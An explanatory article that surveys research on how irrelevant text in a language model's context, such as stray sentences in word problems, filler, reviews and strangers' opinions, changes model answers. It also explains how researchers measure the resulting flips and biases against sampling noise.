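# How irrelevant information in the context window bends model judgments

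## What counts as irrelevant information, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text so far. People now use these models for writing and for decisions such as choosing a hotel, sorting patients by urgency, or screening job applications. The text given to the model nearly always contains more than the decision requires. It may include a stranger's review, an old conversation about something else, or the applicant's first name. Models, like people applying a fixed rule, sometimes fail to ignore these details. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much models' answers change when someone adds text that should make no difference.

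### What a context window holds

The context window is all the text a model can take into account when it produces an answer. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens for current Claude models, enough for several long novels. The user's question may take up twenty. The window also holds the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, which users usually don't see), every earlier message and reply, any documents and images, the results of tools such as web search, and descriptions of the tools.

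Chatbots with a memory feature add notes about the user to the context window. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that distils past ChatGPT conversations into such notes and carries them into new conversations. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and the reply takes account of a need for strong air conditioning that came up in earlier travel planning. That note is useful for choosing a hotel, but it could also appear in a conversation where it is irrelevant.

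These pieces come from different authors and serve different purposes, but the model computes one result from all of them. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the context as a set of components, c₁ to cₙ, covering instructions, outside knowledge, tools, memory and so on. Together they determine a single probability distribution:

P(answer | c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

These models use the transformer architecture, in which every token can attend to every other token, as Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains. Roughly, this means the numbers computed for one token can depend on the numbers for any other. No separate step removes irrelevant material first, so the same calculation that takes in a passage must also cancel its effect if the passage is to have no influence.

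### Relevant to the subject, irrelevant to the decision

Suppose a traveller wants an assistant to find the cheapest hotel that offers free cancellation and is within a ten-minute walk of the station. Hotel A meets every requirement. Hotel B costs less but doesn't offer free cancellation. While searching, the assistant also retrieves a review that praises Hotel B's lobby. The review is on topic but gives no reason to book Hotel B. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, use this example to introduce their experiments on passages that a model merely encounters, and they precisely define the difference between being on topic and bearing on the choice.

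Call the task information X and the decision rule R. The correct answer is then a function of the task information alone:

y* = g_R(X)

Here X contains the prices, distances and cancellation policies, and R is the traveller's instruction. The lobby review is not an input to the function, so if adding it leaves X unchanged, y* cannot change and the review is irrelevant.

Under this definition, whether a text is irrelevant depends on the rule and on whether the text changes X. If the traveller also asks for a handsome lobby, the rule changes and the review becomes relevant. If the review mentions that Hotel A has just withdrawn free cancellation, X changes and the answer may change too. Experimenters therefore have to make sure that the text they add doesn't change X. Zheng and colleagues manually checked that no review in their product-choice tasks altered a listed price or specification or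 reported a defective product.

The definition also assumes that the facts in X are settled. In ordinary life, a well-kept lobby might be weak evidence of a well-run hotel, and someone unsure about the other facts could reasonably give it a little weight. If the traveller simply asks which hotel to book, there is no g_R, and other guests' experiences are legitimate reasons, as Zheng and colleagues accept for open-ended recommendations generally.

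### Four measures and a worked example

Every measurement starts from a baseline, the same task given to the same model without the added text. The exposure effect is the change in how often the model gives some answer y once the text is present. Zheng and colleagues write it as

Δ_y = 100 × [v_y(with the text) − v_y(baseline)]

where v_y is the rate or probability of answer y, between 0 and 1. If the lobby review raises the rate at which a model picks Hotel B from 10% to 25%, the exposure effect is 15 percentage points.

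Accuracy change applies the same subtraction to correct answers across a set of questions. A directional shift is a change in how often the model gives one type of answer, such as "yes", "approve" or the more cautious option, correct or not. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes.

Different measures of the effect can give very different results. For example, a model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly at baseline, then answer all 100 again with an irrelevant paragraph added to each.

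| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong at baseline | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, but 20 answers changed, so the flip rate is 20%, assuming the 20 questions in the last cell kept the same wrong answer. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a study of models compressed to run on cheaper hardware, gives a formula relating accuracy to flips. The new score equals the old score plus the number of flips times (2f − 1)/N, where N is the number of questions and f is the share of flips that go from wrong to right. When f is one half, the score stays the same however many answers flip.

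In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found such cancellation throughout their work on compressed models, even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways and a wrong one can be corrected in only one. Their explanation is that models tend to choose wrong answers by a smaller margin, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. With one form of compression, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

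A model's answers can also shift in one direction while its accuracy stays nearly the same. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave small image-reading models yes-or-no questions about pictures and inserted unrelated Wikipedia text. On one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, now an old model, rose by 0.1 points. But its rate of "yes" answers fell by 7.9 points and 9.0% of its answers flipped, so nearly all the flips must have been from yes to no. Accuracy barely changed because only about half of the flips led to the correct answer.

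Published flip rates are not always comparable, because papers count flips differently. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and report that counting them on multiple-choice tests would raise their figures by 20 to 40%. *JevOut* (2026) covers only questions the model first got right, and counts only changes to one wrong answer fixed in advance. But it tries many added contexts and counts a question if any of them produces that change, which will find more flips than adding a single random paragraph.

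### Separating the effect from chance

The table above has a problem: it could have come about with no added paragraph at all.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that software usually picks each token by a random draw weighted by the model's probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling the randomness. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) treats it as established that runs can still differ at such settings. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared runs across different hardware and found that the variation was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

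Suppose the model always gets 50 of the 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. Its expected accuracy is 70%. If every question is asked twice with nothing changed, each of the 40 uncertain questions has a one-in-four chance of going from right to wrong, and the same chance of going from wrong to right. The expected result is 10 flips in each direction, which matches the table exactly.

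Comparing a single run with the text to a single run without it cannot establish a flip effect, because the model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Measuring that variation requires running the unchanged prompt many times. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) sampled each question 20 times without irrelevant text and 20 times with it (two samples for each of ten passages of made-up words). They measured the absolute change in each question's success rate and called the average across questions instability.

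This measure also needs a correction. Absolute values cannot cancel, so leftover noise always pushes the average upward. In the coin-toss example, 20 samples per condition would still produce an apparent instability of about 5 points. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by drawing both "conditions" from the baseline samples, then subtract it. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, accuracy changed by 0.0 points, but the corrected instability was 4.3 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, the success rate fell by 19.7 points after correction, so noise does not explain all the flips. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), studies of bias in medicine rarely compare the share of answers that change with a patient's race or sex to the share that change when nothing is changed.

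When a model's weights are public, researchers can read its answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, as Zheng and colleagues did for several of their tasks. Probabilities also capture shifts that don't change the top answer. If the probability of the right answer drops from 95% to 60%, the exposure effect is 35 points, but the top answer stays the same. On a two-option question, a drop from 52% to 48% flips the top answer, though the effect is only 4 points.

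### Where people disagree about relevance

The rule is clear enough for hotels and exam questions, but often less so in medicine. A patient's sex can change which diagnosis is likely and which drug is safe. The scoring guide in *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, faults advice that is clearly unsafe for a patient's age, sex or pregnancy status, so a model that ignored sex altogether would do badly on it.

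Researchers who want to treat a patient's sex as irrelevant must choose cases where it doesn't affect the clinical answer, and their choices can be disputed. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance across 19 cases that the researchers considered to have little or no association with these traits. Some of the cases involve chest pain, which seems a doubtful choice when varying sex, because the likelihood of heart disease differs between men and women. *MedQA-MM* (2026) is more cautious, and its instructions treat the claim that a detail makes no clinical difference as provisional until a clinician has reviewed it.

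Asking models whether information is relevant doesn't settle whether it is. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), researchers assigned models a gender and asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case, and whether it was necessary. Llama 3.1 8B called it relevant in 23.1% of cardiology cases when playing a woman and in 30.8% when playing a man. For infectious diseases, with the model's own gender left unspecified, GPT-4.1 called the patient's gender relevant in 20% of cases but necessary in 40%, which is inconsistent because necessary information must also be relevant.

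Group membership is plainly relevant under some laws. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites the American military draft, which applies to men and not to women, and employers' duty to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks it reviewed, 32 were based on treating all groups alike. The paper separates questions of fact from questions of value, which are harder. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of questions about whether to raise the representation of Black or white Americans in an occupation. The answer key favors equal treatment for sewing machine operators, where representation is fairly balanced, and raising Black representation among university teachers, where Black Americans are badly underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the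 second answer and say that race was irrelevant to both questions.

People can similarly disagree about what is morally irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories, such as ones about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral dilemmas. They removed stories such as the death of a relative, because grief might excuse a person from ordinary duties. A reader who thinks that minor unpleasant experiences also partly excuse bad behaviour might have removed a few more.

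### Changed, wrong and unfair

The claims that an answer changed, that it became wrong, and that it became unfair each need their own evidence.

A baseline and enough repetition are sufficient to show that irrelevant information changes a model's answer, but the new answer may be no worse. If two hotels meet every requirement at the same price and a review switches the model's choice from one to the other, the traveller has lost nothing. Similarly, in some of the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the model chooses between a more and a less cautious action, and neither is the correct answer.

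An answer is an error only if a rule determines the right answer. Booking Hotel B is an error because it breaks the traveller's stated condition. In the table, ten answers went from wrong to right and ten went from right to wrong, and there was no better reason for the first set of changes than for the second.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* uses counterfactual fairness, which counts a prediction as fair if changing only the person's demographic traits would not change it. The researchers give a model two case descriptions that differ in one such trait. If the diagnoses differ by more than chance, the trait caused the difference, though the test can't show why. The test also assumes that the trait ought not to matter, so it would mark the legally correct answer to a question about the military draft as unfair.

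If a lobby review misleads every traveller equally, it causes errors without discriminating against anyone. A model can also be unfair without breaking a rule. Suppose two loan applications are identical except for the applicants' names, and both are so close to the line that a lender could defend approving or refusing either. If the model approves one and refuses the other because of the names, neither decision is wrong under the lending rule, but the model has treated the refused applicant unfairly.

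## Do irrelevant passages make models get answers wrong?

An unrelated sentence can't change the right answer to an arithmetic problem, so on tasks like this researchers can count errors without arguing over which answer is fairer or more sensible. Irrelevant passages that resemble the material a model needs cause many errors. Meaningless filler barely changes the average score of most strong models, though it still changes some of their individual answers.

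### One stray sentence in a school problem

Here is a simple word problem: "A bakery sells muffins in boxes of 6. Nadia buys 4 boxes and gives away 3 muffins. How many muffins does she have left?" The answer is 6 × 4 − 3 = 21. Adding the sentence "Nadia's brother bought 9 muffins there last week" just before the question doesn't change the answer, but a model that uses every number in the problem might add or subtract 9.

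Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, used additions like this to build a test called GSM-IC. They chose 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic questions, keeping only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve. From these they generated 58,052 variants, each with one irrelevant sentence added. The sentences varied in whether they were on the problem's topic, whether they mentioned a relative or neighbour of its characters, and whether they contained a number of similar size to those in the problem. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers.

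They tested two OpenAI models of the time, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. With a chain of thought (reasoning the model writes before its answer), code-davinci-002 solved 95 of the 100 original problems. But no more than 18% of the problems solved in their original form were still solved whichever type of irrelevant sentence was added.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because a model fails the whole problem if it gets a single variant wrong. If each problem has 40 variants and a model gets each one right 96% of the time, independently, it will get all 40 right for only about 20% of problems. The result shows that these models were unreliable, but it doesn't measure how often one stray sentence causes an error.

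The size of the irrelevant number made no notable difference, but the overlap in wording between the irrelevant sentence and the problem mattered. Telling the models to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" improved performance, as did showing them a worked example that contained some. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer also helped. At least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the variants, so the models could solve nearly all of them, but the irrelevant sentence made them less likely to do so on any given attempt.

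Shi and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether accuracy falls because of the extra words, the extra number or the sentence's apparent relevance. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) separates these by comparing irrelevant clauses that read like a natural part of the story with filler of the same length. Filler without digits had no measurable effect. Filler containing the same number as the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the model answered directly and by 5.2 points when it reasoned first. The plausible clauses lowered accuracy by around 10 points in both cases, so apparent relevance adds to the harm done by the number alone. Their effect was about 1.5 times that of the filler with a number when the model answered directly and twice as large when it reasoned first.

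*DAGGER* (2026) also found that irrelevant information lowers accuracy, in this case on arithmetic problems in Bengali. The most harmful additions gave quantities for people or things connected to the subject of the problem. On one set of problems, the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length did much better, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on another set, but it started at 26.4%, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

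### More distractors and longer reasoning

A distractor is an irrelevant passage placed in the context, often one that resembles the relevant material. GSM-IC adds only one per problem. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems from diagrams so they could vary both the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps. In their test, GSM-DC, each point in a diagram is a quantity, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and arrows show which quantities determine which others. A program picks a path through the diagram that leads to the answer. Quantities off the path become distractors, and the program turns everything into sentences and shuffles them.

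The researchers gave six models problems with 1 to 15 distractors and 2 to 5 reasoning steps, using 100 problems for each combination. Their main measure, step accuracy, counts a solution as correct only if every equation in it is correct and uses only quantities the model has already worked out. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen reduced step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1.

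The models' final answers held up better than their reasoning steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the five worked examples in each prompt, which taught the models the required format. Luck probably contributed too, because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5. With only five possible answers, a blind guess is right a fifth of the time. Judging the models by their final answers alone would therefore show less damage than the step scores suggest, but there is also less reason to trust those answers.

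Distractors did more harm when the reasoning was longer. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rises from 0.11 at two reasoning steps to 0.49 at five. The trend is plausible, but an exponent of 0.49 doesn't fit the step accuracies above. It implies that going from one distractor to fifteen multiplies the error rate by 3.8, which is impossible when the error rate starts at 57%. The error rate actually rose to 81%, which gives an exponent of about 0.13.

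Questions about documents provide similar but weaker evidence. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) added unrelated passages to lengthen the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions that need one fact, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that combine several. However, they kept only one extract of up to 256 tokens around each answer, and the questions that combine facts draw on more than one document. Some extracts probably lacked a necessary fact, so part of the larger fall may come from the model guessing less accurately in longer contexts.

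### Lookalikes, filler and length

Adding passages to a context may introduce plausible wrong answers. It also adds text unrelated to the question and makes the input longer. If researchers only add documents and measure the drop in score, they can't tell these causes apart.

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. Their employer, Chroma, makes software that finds relevant passages for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that long contexts cause problems, but it published the code.

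The researchers hid a sentence in a long stretch of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answers. In one case, they asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence contained the answer, which was to write every week. A distractor contained a college professor's advice to write every day. The essays were unrelated filler.

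Accuracy fell as the filler grew, even with no distractor present. It fell faster when the hidden sentence was worded less like the question. The models handled these less similar pairs well in short contexts, so the difficulty of the question alone can't explain the decline. One distractor lowered accuracy further and four lowered it more, and the damage grew as the input got longer. Some distractors were much more harmful than others, even though all four were close variations on the same sentence.

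When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An accuracy score counts both as errors, but a user who gets no answer knows to keep looking.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the context at a fixed size, up to 128,000 tokens, to separate the effect of misleading passages from the effect of length. One passage contained the answer. The rest of the context mixed misleading passages, which were about the subject of the question but didn't answer it, with filler, which was either random Wikipedia text or repeated sentences like "The grass is green." The researchers varied the share of misleading passages from 0 to 100%.

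A small share of misleading passages did most of the harm. In one test of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total loss in accuracy occurred as the misleading share rose from 0 to 10%. If every misleading passage did equal harm, that increase would account for only 10% of the loss. The same pattern appeared in most combinations of dataset and model, though all the models were open. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that passages compete for the model's attention, and misleading ones compete far more strongly than filler.

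The "first drop" in the title is a tenth of a 128,000-token context, or about 100 passages of 100 to 150 tokens each. The experiment shows that the first hundred misleading passages do much more damage than the next hundred, which is a weaker claim than saying one bad document is enough to ruin the results. The finding still matters to people building search tools, because removing half the misleading passages from a badly contaminated context may help very little.

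### When there is nothing to be distracted by

Adding text to the input can make models less accurate even when that text has no content. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler in between. They first asked models to copy out the facts and the question exactly, to check that they could still find them. Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems lengthened to 30,000 tokens with filler, but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%.

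That filler was ordinary essays, which might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Performance improved but didn't return to normal. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48 points on the simple task of adding three numbers from a list. When the researchers moved the facts to just before the question, with all the spaces ahead of them, performance still fell by up to 20 points. The distance between the facts and the question therefore can't be the only cause.

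Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could use only the facts and the question, which stayed as far apart as before. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama fell from 97% to 47% on the addition task and from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B, the other model they tested this way, lost 15.1 points on GSM8K.

Masked text can't mislead a model, so these losses need another explanation, such as too little training on facts that lie so far apart. But masking may itself cause errors. On a programming test, Llama lost 19.4 points when the gap contained spaces and 50 points when it contained masked tokens. If masking only removed the remaining distraction, the second loss should have been smaller. Some of it probably comes from the unnatural input and would not occur with a long document.

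The larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on the multiple-choice questions, while its score on the addition task stayed perfect throughout. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on GSM8K. The Claude results are hard to use because the published figures for addition and programming are identical, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues couldn't apply masking to any of these models because masking requires access to a model's internal calculations.

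Their remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy alone, in a new short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model copies the right facts, which is easy in this test because they are all in one place.

Length also makes it harder to tell whether filtering works. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens and removed about 20,000 at a time, taking out misleading passages in one version and random ones in the other. Accuracy rose about equally in both versions down to 47,000 tokens. Removing misleading passages was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the remaining distractors in that version and 97% in the other. A developer who adds a filter and sees accuracy rise might credit the removal of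 misleading passages, when removing random ones would have helped just as much.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

However, long, irrelevant text usually does not lower the scores of strong recent models. Zhang and colleagues placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA (hard multiple-choice questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult open-ended questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They tested eight models, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. Their instability measure averages the absolute change in each question's success rate.

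GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four. The results for all eight models on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points after the first column of figures, were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy without the text (%) | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
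| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The last two columns are corrected for sampling noise. Instability isn't a flip rate as defined earlier, although Zhang and colleagues call the changes "prediction flips". An instability score of 5 could mean that 5% of the questions switched between always right and always wrong, or that the success rate on every question moved by 5 points.

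Most averages were stable, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. Nothing in the added text explains either change. Mistral Large 3's average on GPQA fell by only 3.0 points, but its score on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 53.2.

One of GPT-5.4's mistakes with the made-up words was on the sum 22 / 2 + 9, where it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and stopped. It had nearly made the same mistake without them, first choosing 19 and then correcting itself after working out that the total was 20. On another question, about the minimum price of a saw, the model was right with the added text but wrong without it.

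The questions vulnerable to irrelevant passages differ from model to model, so no single list could identify them in advance. On MMLU-Pro, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of zero across models. A model's accuracy tended to change more on questions it got right only some of the time, but this uncertainty was a modest predictor of the size of the change and didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

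GPT-5.4's answers were unstable after made-up words, which were chosen because they contain almost no meaning. The answers were also unstable after random web pages and after a conversation about other benchmark questions. The conversation produced the most instability, perhaps because it looked most like the task. Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect.

More reasoning reduced the problem. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss on the worst-affected tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 improved sharply with just a low level of reasoning. At a high level, its calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

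### Judges that ignore the wrong note

Companies also use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is safe. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such judges on requests that contained unfamiliar slang or references to recent events. The requests sometimes came with a note explaining the unfamiliar term, and sometimes with a note that belonged to a different request.

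On the English requests, the right note raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed unsafe requests and false alarms. The wrong note caused no notable drop on these requests or on a second set in four other languages. This is good evidence that a model can use a helpful explanation and disregard a useless one in the same position. However, the test was fairly easy, because a short definition of a word that doesn't appear in the request is about the easiest kind of irrelevant text to recognise.

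Like accuracy, F1 can stay the same while individual verdicts flip. On the multilingual requests, judges kept the same verdict more than 70% of the time when they received a note of either kind, so nearly 30% of verdicts could still have flipped. The flip measure includes verdicts that would have changed on a second run anyway. Some judges consistently flipped more often than others, and Nemotron-safety-guard flipped most often in all four experiments.

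The judges also kept many verdicts that should have changed. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the safety policy in ways that should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed only about 5%. The irrelevant notes may have had little effect partly because the judges rely on what they learned in training and give little weight to anything new in the prompt.

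### What remains in newer models

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent evidence that strong models still lose a lot of accuracy when given irrelevant text. It tested seven models on 11 datasets covering document questions, reasoning, tool use and alignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the clean versions, 70.8 with a random document added, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with distractors written to resemble the task.

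Those averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 80.2 to 57.0 with the lookalikes, a loss of 23 points instead of 30. Part of that loss may also come from models believing false information rather than being thrown off by irrelevant text. The researchers filtered out distractors that would help a model, but a passage that asserted a false answer could pass the filter.

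The random documents are a cleaner test, and their results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12.4 points on GPQA after reading a random document, whereas none of the eight models that read made-up words lost more than 3.0 points on that benchmark. The two experiments used different models, prompts and kinds of text, so we can't tell which difference matters. Real documents may be harder to ignore than gibberish, or the newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

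The papers also disagree about reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy in noisy contexts declined as models used more reasoning tokens, while Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning made answers more stable. They could both be right if the effect depends on the type of noise. Made-up words give a model nothing to reason about, so extra steps are a chance to catch mistakes, but irrelevant text that looks relevant can enter the reasoning and be carried from step to step. The decline that Lee and colleagues found may also partly reflect harder questions, which take more reasoning and which models get wrong more often. Tools had a similarly mixed effect. They improved results on clean inputs but worsened them on noisy ones, where the models trusted what the tools returned too much.

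Irrelevant text therefore causes arithmetic errors in fewer cases than it once did. Filler without digits no longer measurably lowers accuracy on school math problems, and 10,000 tokens of gibberish barely affect GPT-5.5's average scores. Individual answers still change, even in GPT-5.5, which lost 10.0 points on its worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro with reasoning off. Irrelevant passages that look relevant are a bigger concern, but the evidence about them is older. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the GPT-5.5 results come only from tests with made-up words, so it is still unclear how well that model resists a convincing distractor.

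## Can a passage steer a choice it gives no reason for?

Ordinary irrelevant passages push models' answers in predictable directions, sometimes very far and sometimes toward ones that are plainly wrong. This does more damage than random noise, because many random errors cancel over thousands of decisions while consistent errors add up, and because someone could pick a passage for its effect. It is less clear how much of this is a failure to ignore irrelevant text and how much is a sensible inference that the text was supplied for a reason.

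### Reports from other workplaces

Zheng and colleagues gave eight models 24 everyday choices an organisation might face. In one, an arts centre has eighty sets of greeting cards to fold and a new way of folding them. It can try the method on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. The choice has no correct answer, but trying ten sets first is more cautious.

Before the question, the model read a made-up digest of an insurer's records from small factories and repair shops. In one version, new procedures looked fine at first but failed with repeated use, while in the other they kept working. Both versions said that the records covered many unrelated processes and were not recommendations for any particular workplace.

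Each model answered each question 120 times per condition, across six prompt formats and both orders of the options. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the less cautious option.

| Model | No passage | After reports of failure | After reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.7 | 39.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 66.2 |
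| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2 | 16.9 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9 | 19.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7 | 6.7 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8 | 0.7 | 82.7 |

Every model mostly chose caution after the reports of failure and mostly chose against it after the reports of success. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from choosing caution about half the time to choosing it almost every time, a shift of 49.9 percentage points.

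The three commercial models moved more than the five open ones, even though they are stronger. After reports of failure, the commercial models shifted by 42.0 points on average and the open models by 14.1. After reports of success, the shifts were 31.7 and 21.5 points. However, the commercial models ran with reasoning switched off and could write at most 32 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how they behave when they have room to think. Zheng and colleagues tested the commercial models only on these 24 choices, so the study's other results all come from the open models.

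The direction of these effects is better established than their size. With only 24 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's largest shift runs from 34 to 65 points, and the effect of the failure reports on Gemma and Mistral could be zero. The average effect of the failure reports on the open models also ranged from 8.5 to 24.4 points, depending on how the prompt labelled the options and where it told the model to answer only with a letter.

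### Strangers' opinions

Zheng and colleagues wrote the insurer's digests with GPT-5.6, so they also tested passages that people had posted on Reddit. The topics were buying or renting a home, wind or nuclear power, and remote or office work, and each had five situations. In one situation, a person who expects to stay in the same community must choose between buying and renting. One passage is by someone who hates renting and likes fixing things, and the other is by a former homeowner who loves being able to call maintenance when the washing machine breaks.

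Replacing one opinion with its opposite changed the probability of the favoured choice by 55.5 points for housing, 39.9 for energy and 27.8 for work. The housing change is large given how little evidence the opinion provides. A stranger's contentment might be weak evidence that renting is pleasant, but it isn't evidence about the person who has to decide.

A passage might also shift a preference just by bringing up the subject. To check, the researchers used neutral Reddit posts on the same topics, such as an explanation of the difference between an apartment and a condominium. The opinions on housing and energy moved the models 13 to 32 points further toward the option each opinion favoured than the neutral posts did. The evidence is weaker for work, where the opinions' extra effect over a neutral post could be zero. The neutral posts about work by themselves raised the preference for remote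 work by 7.9 points, though that too could be chance.

### Bad reviews that help a product

Preferences about housing have no right answer, so the researchers also wrote 24 shopping tasks with one correct choice each. In one task, a shopper wants the cheapest charger that delivers at least 65 watts, has two USB ports and an Australian plug, and costs no more than A$60. Charger A delivers 65 watts and costs A$49. Charger B costs A$44 but delivers only 60 watts, so A is the right choice. The prompt includes a statement that the listed specifications are authoritative.

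The model first read three short reviews of one of the chargers, about things like its packaging, its labels and the politeness of customer service. In the main comparison, reviews like these raised the average probability of choosing the wrong product from 9.1% to 19.9%. The increase was larger when the wrong product broke a requirement (13.5 percentage points) than when it met every requirement but cost more (8.1 points).

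That comparison averages two conditions, praise for the wrong product and criticism of the right one, and nearly all of the effect comes from the first. The full results show why. They give the change in the wrong product's probability, in points:

| Product reviewed | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Right product | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Wrong product | +19.2 | +17.1 |

Reviews criticizing the wrong product's packaging pushed models toward that product almost as much as reviews praising it. The product being reviewed mattered much more than what the reviews said. All five models showed this pattern, though Llama 3.3 70B shifted by only about 3.5 points after either kind of review, while Mistral shifted by 25.8 points after criticism and 29.9 after praise.

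The effect can't come only from the model favoring whichever product the text names, regardless of what else it says, because naming the right product didn't make the model more likely to pick it. The right product had some room to gain. Praising the wrong product multiplied its odds by about four, and the same boost for the right product would have cut the wrong one's probability from 9.1% to about 2.5%, but that probability stayed at about 9%.

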